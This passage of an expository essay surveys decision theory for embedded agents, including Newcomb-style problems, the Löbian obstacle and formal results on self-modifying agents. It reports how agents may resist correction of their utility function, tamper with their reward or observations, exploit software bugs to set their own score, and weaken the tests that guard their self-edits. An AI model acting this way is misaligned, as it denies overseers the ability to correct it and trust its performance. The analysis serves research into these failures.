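Now he arrives at a junction. With this plan, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so his credence that he is at the first is $1/(1+2/3)$, or 0.6. Suppose he reconsiders $p$, both for this junction and for any that follows. His expected payoff is

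$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p)$$

Keeping to $p=2/3$ gives 1.6, but $p=1/3$ gives the maximum, 1.8. He would like to continue half as often as he planned, although his tastes are the same and he knew all along that he would reach a junction. If he acted on this every night, his average payoff would drop from 4/3 to 1.

Part of the trouble is that the credence of 0.6 assumes the plan he is about to abandon. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should be 75% sure that he is at the first junction, and the same calculation then gives 1/2 as his best probability of continuing. Only a driver who already continues with probability $p=4/9$ gets the same probability back from the calculation. His expected payoff is about 1.19, which is less than under the original plan.

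Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. At a junction, the driver decides only what to do there, and he should hold his choice at the other junction fixed at the planned 2/3 chance of continuing. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first junction is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1. Since he doesn't know which junction he is at, continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

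This is causal choice, with the other junction taking the place of the twin in the other room. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test, provided the agent's credences match how often its plan takes it to each decision, though a plan that passes need not be optimal. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses the same causal reading for games with several forgetful players and proves that an equilibrium always exists. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses it in algorithms that search for good strategies.

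Bad plans can pass the test too. Suppose the robot that forgets its first turn before it reaches the second door gets 2 for two right turns, 1 for two left turns, and nothing for one of each. If it plans to go left twice, then left is the best choice at either door, holding the other turn fixed, so it never finds the better plan by checking one turn at a time. And if the driver can't randomise, no plan passes the test, as Wei Dai's post on the absent-minded driver points out, although always continuing is clearly the best plan available. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember or recompute the plan he made in the bar. The updateless calculation in the post treats the trip as a short program that calls the driver's decision rule twice, and finds the rule with the highest average payoff without using the probability of being at the first junction.

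In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) doubted that Aumann and colleagues had found the only correct analysis. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would make a driver think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They were also unconvinced by Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, which models the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. That game has an additional equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues, giving an average payoff of 2, which no single driver can achieve.

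In their own variant, the driver can modify his policy. A program computes his probability of continuing at each junction, then lets him type Y to carry out the result or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program computed 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, the earlier calculation gives 1.8 for erasing the program and 1.6 for keeping it. By that calculation, 4/9 is the only probability that no replacement improves on. So whether the driver keeps to the best plan depends on whether he can change just his next action or the rule behind all his later ones.

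### Evidence from the next action or the whole policy

An evidential agent that acts more than once has to decide how much of its own behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that there are two natural answers. After history $h_{<t}$, an *action-evidential* agent that is considering action $a_t$ predicts its next percept from the left-hand probability below. A *policy-evidential* agent uses the right-hand one, where $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is the policy it will follow from the next step until the end of its life at step $m$:

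$$\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)\qquad\qquad \mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})$$

In their example, the agent may have the parasite that makes people fond of cats. Having the parasite has a utility of −10, seeing a doctor who can test for and remove it −4, and petting a kitten +1. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as a sign of good health, so it skips the doctor even though no kitten has appeared. The action-evidential agent does not treat its response to a kitten as evidence until it meets one, so it sees the doctor.

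Everitt and colleagues prove that for a causal agent, however, planning with the whole policy gives the same predictions as planning with the next action. This is because a causal agent evaluates a future action as if it had set that action from outside, and an action set from outside carries no information about what came before it.

A causal agent may still want a different policy. Suppose it can sign a contract before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast. The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for two-boxing. The agent signs because the penalty will make it one-box, the predictor will foresee this, and the box will contain the million. Both kinds of evidential agent turn the contract down because they are going to one-box anyway.

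The policy-evidential agent takes its whole future policy into account, but it isn't updateless, because it conditions on everything it has seen and plans afresh at each step. If it can look into the opaque box before choosing, it refuses, because it knows that it would take both boxes once it saw the contents. An updateless agent can look and still take only the opaque box. The policy-evidential agent would also refuse to pay Nesov's predictor after seeing tails, because it conditions on that observation.

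### Actions the agent knows it will not take

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model assigns every action positive probability. Without this assumption, the evidential score may be undefined, since $P(s\mid a)$ has $P(a)$ in its denominator. An agent that has access to its own program and enough time to run it will know what it is going to do, so it will assign every other action probability zero.

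Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it proves that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Yet given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5.

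The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which, if one can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", one can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets $0". Suppose $P$ were provable. The agent would find the proof, take the 5 and get $5, which would make the first half of $P$ true. The second half would also be true, because the agent did not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem $P$ is provable, and the agent takes the 5 because of that proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no error.

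Adding some uncertainty removes the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. A robot that always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then associate turning right with being broken, and keep turning left for a bad reason. Forcing the agent to try every action occasionally, at times it can't predict, gives it real data about all of them. But the data may show the effects of one-off actions rather than those of a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not predict a single random theft, which the applicant could then profit from, but would reject an applicant with a settled habit of stealing.

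Updateless choice doesn't avoid the problem. To compare policies, the agent has to say what would happen if it had a policy that it can work out it doesn't have. Causal choice does better here, because its formula never conditions on $a$. But it needs the payoff of each action $a$ in every state, even if the agent never takes that action, and it needs someone to specify which event in the world counts as the action. Whoever writes down the problem from outside usually supplies both. Demski and Garrabrant remark that separating the agent from the world around it is already most of the work.

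In some problems, a perfectly informed agent can't make a consistent choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an offer with two options. The safe option gives a certain reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would always prefer the one it was not going to choose. The paper drops the assumption that the agent knows every logical fact. Instead, the agent faces a long series of decisions, tests rules of thumb with high estimated rewards, and rejects those whose estimates repeatedly prove too high. Over a series of such offers, it learns to take the safe option, because the other gives no reward whenever the agent takes it.

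### Predictors that read the program

An updateless agent assumes that a predictor responds to the agent's policy, but a predictor that has the agent's source code can also respond to features of the program that don't affect the policy.

Suppose two robots play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and each reads the other's code first. Program A cooperates if the other robot's code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. Two robots running A get 3 each. If one owner submits A, the other gets at most 2 by submitting anything else, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*. It sustains cooperation between self-interested players in a single round.

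Now one owner adds a comment to her copy of A and changes nothing else. The edited program, B, still compares the opponent's code with the original text of A. Whatever code A and B read, they make the same choice, so they have the same policy. But when B plays A, B sees the code it is looking for and cooperates, while A sees an unfamiliar comment and defects. A robot running B gets 0 where a robot running A would have got 3. To predict this, the environment term has to include the program itself. (More robust programs look for a proof of how the other will behave, instead of comparing text.)

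*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has computed the same function, and it pets the kitten because the parasite has not. It also does better than causal and evidential agents in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver who is a good judge of character will rescue someone from the desert only if that person will pay on reaching town. But A and B compute the same function, so asking which output is best doesn't distinguish between them, and the agent would have to treat the wording of its code as a further fact about the world.

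The bigger gap is that nobody has a satisfactory general account of what would follow if a function had a different output. If a function returns 10, supposing that it returns 5 is a contradiction, like supposing that 7 is even, and the five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can go wrong when it reasons from such a contradiction. It is also unclear how to treat near-copies. An exact copy of a program computes the same function, but a sibling, or a rough model in a predictor's head, computes only a similar one. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over near-copies should fall off sharply as the similarity declines, and then ask how that would work.

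### What the causal theorist can answer

Many philosophers reject the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer. They think the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and that someone who faces an empty opaque box does best to take the $1,000 as well. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. A causal theorist can agree that it would be good to *be* a one-boxer, and even pay for a contract to become one, without agreeing that one-boxing is rational for an agent who has no contract.

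Another reply still has the agent choose by the causal effects of its actions, but changes its beliefs about where it is. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent should wonder whether it is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues give each possibility a probability of one half. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, and outside it, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected causal effect of one-boxing is therefore a gain of $499,500.

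Cooper and colleagues find that when the predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, there are always beliefs about the agent's location under which causal choice permits the best policy. It may also permit worse policies, as with the robot at the two doors. If the response can jump suddenly, there are problems in which no reasonable account of such beliefs always makes the best policy causally acceptable. The reply is also harder to defend when the predictor simulates nobody and relies on, say, a personality test. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, but a committed causal theorist could reasonably reject this suggestion.

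I would not expect more examples to settle this dispute, because the two sides mostly agree about what happens in the ones we have.

A thought experiment can show that plausible principles conflict. Here, the driver can't follow both the principle that he should stick to his plan unless he learns something new and the principle that he should choose whatever shared probability maximises his expected payoff at the junction. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that decision theory "cannot give sharp answers" to the question of which principle to give up.

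We also can't learn from a thought experiment how often an agent will meet the situation it describes, and the best policy depends on that. Suppose a second predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Nesov's. A policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 per meeting with Nesov's predictor but forgoes $10,000 per meeting with the second, so it is the better policy only if Nesov's predictor is at least about twice as common. An updateless agent has to estimate this ratio before it has observed anything, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world could foresee all the possibilities it would need to weigh.

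## Proofs about agents that can choose their next policy

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver could type N to erase the program choosing his actions and install another. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that has this option at every step. Whether the option is harmful depends on how the agent values a future in which a different policy determines its actions.

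Each action in their model is a pair:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\;p_{t+1})$$

The world action $\check a_t$ goes to the environment, and the name $p_{t+1}$ determines which policy will choose the next action. The names could be computer programs that an interpreter turns into policies. An agent that always picks the name of its current policy never modifies itself. In this sense a Q-learning robot doesn't modify itself either, because it follows the same history policy even as its table of estimates changes.

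Any set of names leaves some policies unnamed. A policy has to specify an action after every history, and histories now include the names chosen so far. For each name $p$, there is a history in which the agent's first action was to choose $p$. We can define a policy that, after each of these histories, acts differently from the policy named $p$. This policy differs from every named policy, so it has no name. With two world actions and three names, for example, an agent has six possible actions, each combining a world action with a name. There are then $6^3 = 216$ ways to respond to three such histories, but only three names. This matters little, because Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

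An agent that modifies itself in this way can still be modelled as a policy. The policies in the model are deterministic, so the first policy and the percepts determine every later choice of name. If we delete the names from the record, a single history policy describes all of the agent's world actions, before and after any modification, and it has the same value. The robot in the puddle was different, because the water changed the robot's rule and its history didn't record the change. But an engineer who writes the first policy will still want to know which policies will replace it.

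### Three ways to value a modification

The agent may also be able to edit its utility function $u$, which scores each history between 0 and 1. Its next policy is then one that is optimal for the new function. Let $h$ be the history so far and $h'$ the history one step later. Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the agent's current utility function and policy, and $u'$ and $\pi'$ the ones that will be in force after action $a$. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to score the action:

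$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u'(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\,]
\end{aligned}$$

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An *ignorant* agent scores the whole future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions, even if it has just installed a different one. Agents designed on the assumption that actions can't affect the agent itself are typically ignorant. A *realistic* agent also scores the whole future with its current utility function, but it predicts what the newly installed policy will do.

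Suppose an agent plays chess by submitting moves as text, and its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it attach a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. For illustration, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let good play earn an average of 0.6 per move. After the edit every move is equally good by the new standard, so suppose the agent then plays at random and earns 0.1 per move. The three agents value their options as follows:

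| Agent | Keep the utility function | Set it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit, because a utility of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, and no policy can do better. The realistic agent expects the edit to lead to one good move followed by random play, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it leaves its utility function alone. The ignorant agent expects good play whether or not it makes the edit, so it has no reason to prefer either option. It might also wreck itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

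After the edit, the hedonistic agent has no reason to play chess well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving and resists anyone who tries to restore its old utility function. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and the model doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

The main theorem is that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will switch only to policies that also act optimally by its *original* utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose a worse action than the current policy after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor has lower expected value than keeping the current policy, and an optimal agent won't install it. The policy in force at the next step therefore acts optimally whatever percept arrives, and we can repeat the argument from there.

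Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. The three value functions show that this argument requires the agent to foresee how a modification will change its behaviour and to judge the result by its current goal.

Earlier proofs came close to the result of Everitt and colleagues. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring analysed agents that choose whichever program has the highest value for the next step. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent of this kind never modifies itself if it switches only for a strict improvement. The same rule protects even an ignorant agent, which doesn't recognise the danger of self-modification, because it never sees a new policy as a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties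 in any way, and the realistic agent is still safe. It may, for example, switch to code that behaves the same but runs faster, although the model ignores computation time and so gives it no reason to.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. If a realistic chess agent always opens with the king's pawn, it loses nothing by installing a policy that resigns whenever it has opened with the queen's pawn. This never matters in the model, because the agent always executes the action it chose, but a fault in a real machine could move the queen's pawn instead, and the agent would then resign.

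The proof also assumes that neither the percepts nor the utility depend on which policy the agent has installed. This excludes the cases of the owner who reads her robot's code and of Newcomb's predictor. The causal agent that paid $300,000 for a contract to one-box would install a one-boxing policy for free if it could do so before the predictor examined it. An agent can therefore have a good reason to change its policy when its environment responds to the policy itself.

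The agent is still dualistic. It can change its policy only through a special part of its action, it knows exactly what each change will do, and nothing else in the world can change its policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and acknowledge that it is dualistic. They point out that self-modification may be impossible to define for an embedded agent, since there is no clear line between changing oneself and changing the environment.

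Even where the theorem applies, the agent may not behave as its designers want. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake, which is the problem of corrigibility. It may also remove useful parts of itself. For example, a Q-learning robot might pick a random action 15% of the time in order to learn. These actions lower its expected utility according to its current beliefs, so a realistic agent built this way may modify itself to stop exploring.

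### How small errors of optimisation grow

The theorem requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens if its first choice is only within $\epsilon$ of the best expected value. They show that by step $t$ the policy then in charge can lose up to

$$\min\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

of the value still available from that step on, averaged over what the agent might have seen by then. The reason is short. From the viewpoint of step 1, discounting shrinks a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The first choice may waste at most $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. It can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, because that is the most an agent can obtain.

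With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and reaches the ceiling of 10 at step 67. For example, an agent might have a good button worth 1 per press and a bad button worth nothing. A policy that presses the good button 66 times and the bad one forever after loses only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or about 0.0096, when judged from the start, so the agent can install it and stay within its permitted error. The installed policy switches to the bad button at step 67 without reconsidering, whereas an agent that couldn't modify itself, and that stayed within 0.01 of optimal at every step, would reconsider and keep pressing the good button.

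Errors in an agent's knowledge don't compound in this way. The table gives the worst-case losses for one with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01 in how well it optimises, in its utility function, or in the probabilities it assigns to percepts.

| Source of error | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs about percepts | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

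An agent that perfectly optimises a slightly wrong goal chooses successors that perfectly optimise the same goal, so the mistake stays the same size. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. But an imperfect optimiser can choose a successor that optimises a little less well, and that successor can choose one that is worse still.

The growth is faster for impatient agents. The loss can reach its ceiling by step 9 with $\gamma = 0.5$, but not until step 918 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The average loss can also be small even when the loss in rare cases is severe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the first percept is an alarm one time in a thousand, and the agent installs a policy that acts as badly as possible forever after an alarm. The agent loses 9 units of value when the alarm sounds but only 0.009 on average, which is within the permitted error.

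These are worst cases, and the proof gives no reason to think a typical agent would do so badly. Whether the loss matters is also debatable. By the agent's own discounted standard, it never loses more than $\epsilon$, because the damage comes at times it discounts heavily. Tětek and colleagues reply that designers often introduce a discount factor only to make planning feasible, while still caring about the distant future themselves. That seems right for most of the systems people would worry about.

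### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent could try to rule out such errors by requiring a proof before each change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof uses the current utility function even when the rewrite would change that function, so the machine avoids the chess agent's mistake. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats the machine as an ordinary utility-maximising agent, except that it needs a proof where others need only a calculation.

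The proof requirement causes a problem of its own, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 as the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Before building it, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal. It can prove that the successor will take only actions that $T$ approves. It also needs to know that $T$'s approval can be relied on, so for every statement $\varphi$ of the form "action $b$ achieves the goal", it has to prove

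$$\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

where $\Box\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. But by Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. An agent that could trust its successor in this way could therefore prove that *every* action achieves the goal, including switching itself off or setting fire to the building.

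The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can trust only a successor with an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

An agent can still prove facts about a particular program, as engineers do routinely. If it can work out in advance everything its successor will do, it can check each action directly. It can't do this when the successor will reason about situations the agent hasn't analysed, which is usually the point of building a better one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the difficulty to the first agent having to affirm every judgement the second might make, not just one. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could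 mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

Another response is to weaken the logic. Löb's theorem follows from a few standard principles about what an agent can prove or know, together with the ability to form self-referential sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science become inconsistent with such sentences added, and offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

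A more radical reply is to give up on certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its estimates as it receives new arguments. If it learns that a good argument exists for $X$ being large, it could raise its estimate of $X$ without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent an estimator from trusting itself in this way, because later arguments can still overturn its estimates.

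In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to build on a similar observation by Stuart Armstrong about probabilistic reasoning. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its payoff depends only on how it behaves. This is because any self-modifying policy has the same outward behaviour, and therefore the same payoff, as some policy that doesn't modify itself. However, the agent makes only one choice, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

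They therefore turn to an agent that chooses separately for each observation, for which trust can fail. Like the robot at the two doors, such an agent can get stuck with the worse of two plans because each of its choices is best given the other. It would then benefit from forcing its other choice to fit the better plan. Demski and colleagues get their theorem by assuming that such coordination failures don't occur. They call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

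The Löbian obstacle limits agents that require proof. It is less relevant to the AI systems people have built. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that their recent success came from replacing logic with statistical learning. But an agent that accepts a high expected value in place of a proof is likely to make small optimisation errors, which can compound.

### Tampering with the reward

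A realistic chess agent won't change its utility function to always return 1, but it might reprogram the chessboard to report a win. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent would be changing the input to its utility function, not the function itself.

Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in 2011 with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. Hibbard reconstructs their argument for an agent that maximises reward. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because if it exists it can show the agent the maximum reward of 1. Suppose the agent would earn 0.6 per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Then not using the box is worth at most $0.6P+(1-P)$. Using the box is therefore worth more once $P$ exceeds about 71%, and the agent can become almost certain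 that the box exists by exploring.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse both kinds of interference by drawing a diagram of which variables can affect which others and looking for routes from the agent's actions to its reward. The agent can gain by changing the reward function only if one of these routes passes through that function. Even then, the diagram alone can't show that the agent does gain.

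Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward starts out paying for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the payment for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. What it does depends on how it plans:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
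|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | switches both payments to +1 and collects everything |
| Reward by its current function, foreseeing how changes would affect its later actions | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward by its current function, ignoring such changes | neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Reward by the user's intended function, which it has to learn | goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

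The agent that protects its rock-collecting goal is the same as the realistic agent. The agent that ignores future changes resembles the ignorant agent. Its indifference lets the user correct a mistake, although the same indifference looked like a defect in the chess example. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. I don't think proving more theorems about the same agents can avoid this trade-off, because what counts as an accident depends on what the user wanted.

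An agent that learns the intended function has an incentive to seek better information about it. This is usually welcome, but the agent might interrogate the user by force. The agent also relies on assumptions about how the user's behaviour reveals what she wants, and if these are wrong, it may ignore a genuine correction.

All these results assume that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may want to change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Similarly, the robots in the program equilibrium cooperated only with code they recognised.

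To represent tampering with observations, Everitt and colleagues let the agent tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world rather than directly from its observations. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent earns utility by predicting the next value of a directly observable variable. With genuine observations, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it can only guess, and the average drops to 0.5, so it has an incentive not to fake them. This incentive depends on the agent needing its observations to make predictions, so an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would lose no utility by covering its camera.

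An agent's ordinary actions can sometimes interfere with the program that computes its reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Video games are a standard example of an environment where dualism is accurate, but it holds only as long as the software has no such bugs.

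### Edits that make learning harder

An agent can also damage itself while improving by every measure it checks. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a program that learns from examples and can change how it learns. It accepts an edit if it can prove that the edit increases its utility immediately. This makes it more short-sighted than a realistic agent, which would also consider the edit's later harms.

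Suppose the program learns to sort points on a line into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 1, it can reproduce any labelling of two points, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. Raising the degree by one lets it reproduce any labelling of one more point. The largest number of points for which a set of rules can reproduce every labelling is its *VC dimension*, a standard measure of capacity. A program with too much capacity for its data can fit every example it has seen and still be no better than chance on new ones.

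If the program keeps raising the degree because each increase fits the data a little better, its capacity may grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, still holds if and only if there is a finite bound on the capacity of all the rules the program could ever reach, taken together. Bounding each version separately isn't enough, because a version with a single rule has zero capacity, but infinitely many such versions can together contain every possible rule.

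Wang and colleagues call the conflict between improving now and remaining able to learn the *utility–learning tension*. Their strongest result, in which the program is certain to destroy its guarantee, assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity. That is a large assumption, but a program with an ordinary utility function can also destroy its guarantee if nothing stops it. A program that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. As they acknowledge, large neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theory predicts.

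Their remedy is to require every edit to pass two tests. The edit must improve performance on separate data by a clear margin, and the new version must stay within a capacity limit fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error rate by at least some amount $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the program can make at most 20 edits. This holds only if the program can't edit the tests. If it can, it may have an incentive to weaken them, and a third test added to protect the first two would also need protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and suggest enforcing the tests from outside the program.

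*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the worry to human correction. A program might keep performing well while its edits to itself make it respond less and less to feedback, and tests of its current policy would miss the change. In a small experiment illustrating this, one classifier stopped training at a fixed limit and another continued well past it. Their accuracy barely differed, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both then received the same corrective training, the first improved by 0.50 percentage points on new examples and the second by 0.44.

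This is weak evidence, because the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points are several times larger than the difference between the two classifiers. Also, neither classifier modified itself; the second one only trained for longer. The experiment shows how one might measure a loss of responsiveness to correction, but it doesn't show that self-modification causes such a loss.

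## Formal models that put the agent inside the environment

In Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification, only the agent can replace its policy, and it chooses every action instantly. In a real machine, other parts of the world can also change the policy, and choosing an action takes time. Several formal models drop these assumptions. The first removes instant computation, and the last represents the agent as only a pattern of bits in the world it acts on.

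### Judging programs instead of policies

Stuart Russell separates an agent's *function* from its *program*. The function gives an action for each sequence of perceptions the agent might have had, so it is a history policy. The program is what a particular machine runs to produce those actions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that no real machine can achieve perfect rationality, and proposed *bounded optimality* instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better than its own in the environments it faces.

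Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), state this formally. At each step the machine $M$ runs the program for a fixed time, say a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't produced an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program carries on computing. Let $h(p,q)$ be the history that program $p$ produces in environment $q$, let $P(q)$ be the probability of that environment, and let $u$ score histories. The best program is

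$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\in\Pi^M}\sum_q P(q)\,u(h(p,q))$$

where $\Pi^M$ contains only programs that $M$ can run.

Suppose the cleaning robot's computer is slow. A lookup table answers at once and earns the cautious policy's 8.47. A planner needs two steps for each decision, and the default action is "clean", so the planner follows the cautious policy only every second step and earns 7.58. The two programs would tie on a computer twice as fast. An essay on Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

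The slow planner's actual policy differs from the one it calculates. Bounded optimality therefore still describes behaviour as a policy, but considers only policies, default actions included, that some program on the machine can carry out. It also leaves the optimising to the designer. I. J. Good's older "Type II" rationality also accounts for the resources used in thinking but, as CogSci Summaries points out, requires the agent to manage its own deliberation perfectly.

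### An agent made of bits

Russell and Subramanian's machine can be slow, but nothing in the environment can damage it. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in stages. They start with a program that has limited computing steps and memory and outputs both an action and the program to run next. The next program can be the old one with the latest observation written into it, so remembering is a form of self-modification in this model.

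Moving the agent's code and memory into the environment makes the agent *space-embedded*. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one that actually runs. The model can now represent outside changes to the agent, such as water getting into the robot's case or an owner installing an update. It no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, since the environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory and read actions from it. No agent can do well in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving every other agent 1.

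At this stage an outside device still runs the code, and does so instantly however long the computation. When the environment does the computing as well, the agent is *space-time-embedded*. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the string of bits that makes up the agent at step $t$, $\rho$ is the environment's rule for what those bits become, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on that step. The best agent is the initial string $\pi_1$ with the highest value among strings no longer than the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the string can grow to any length the environment allows.

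In Leike's product, the policy and the environment each supplied a probability at every step, whereas here only $\rho$ does. The symbol $\pi$ no longer stands for a rule, and the only thing left to choose in the formula is $\pi_1$. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

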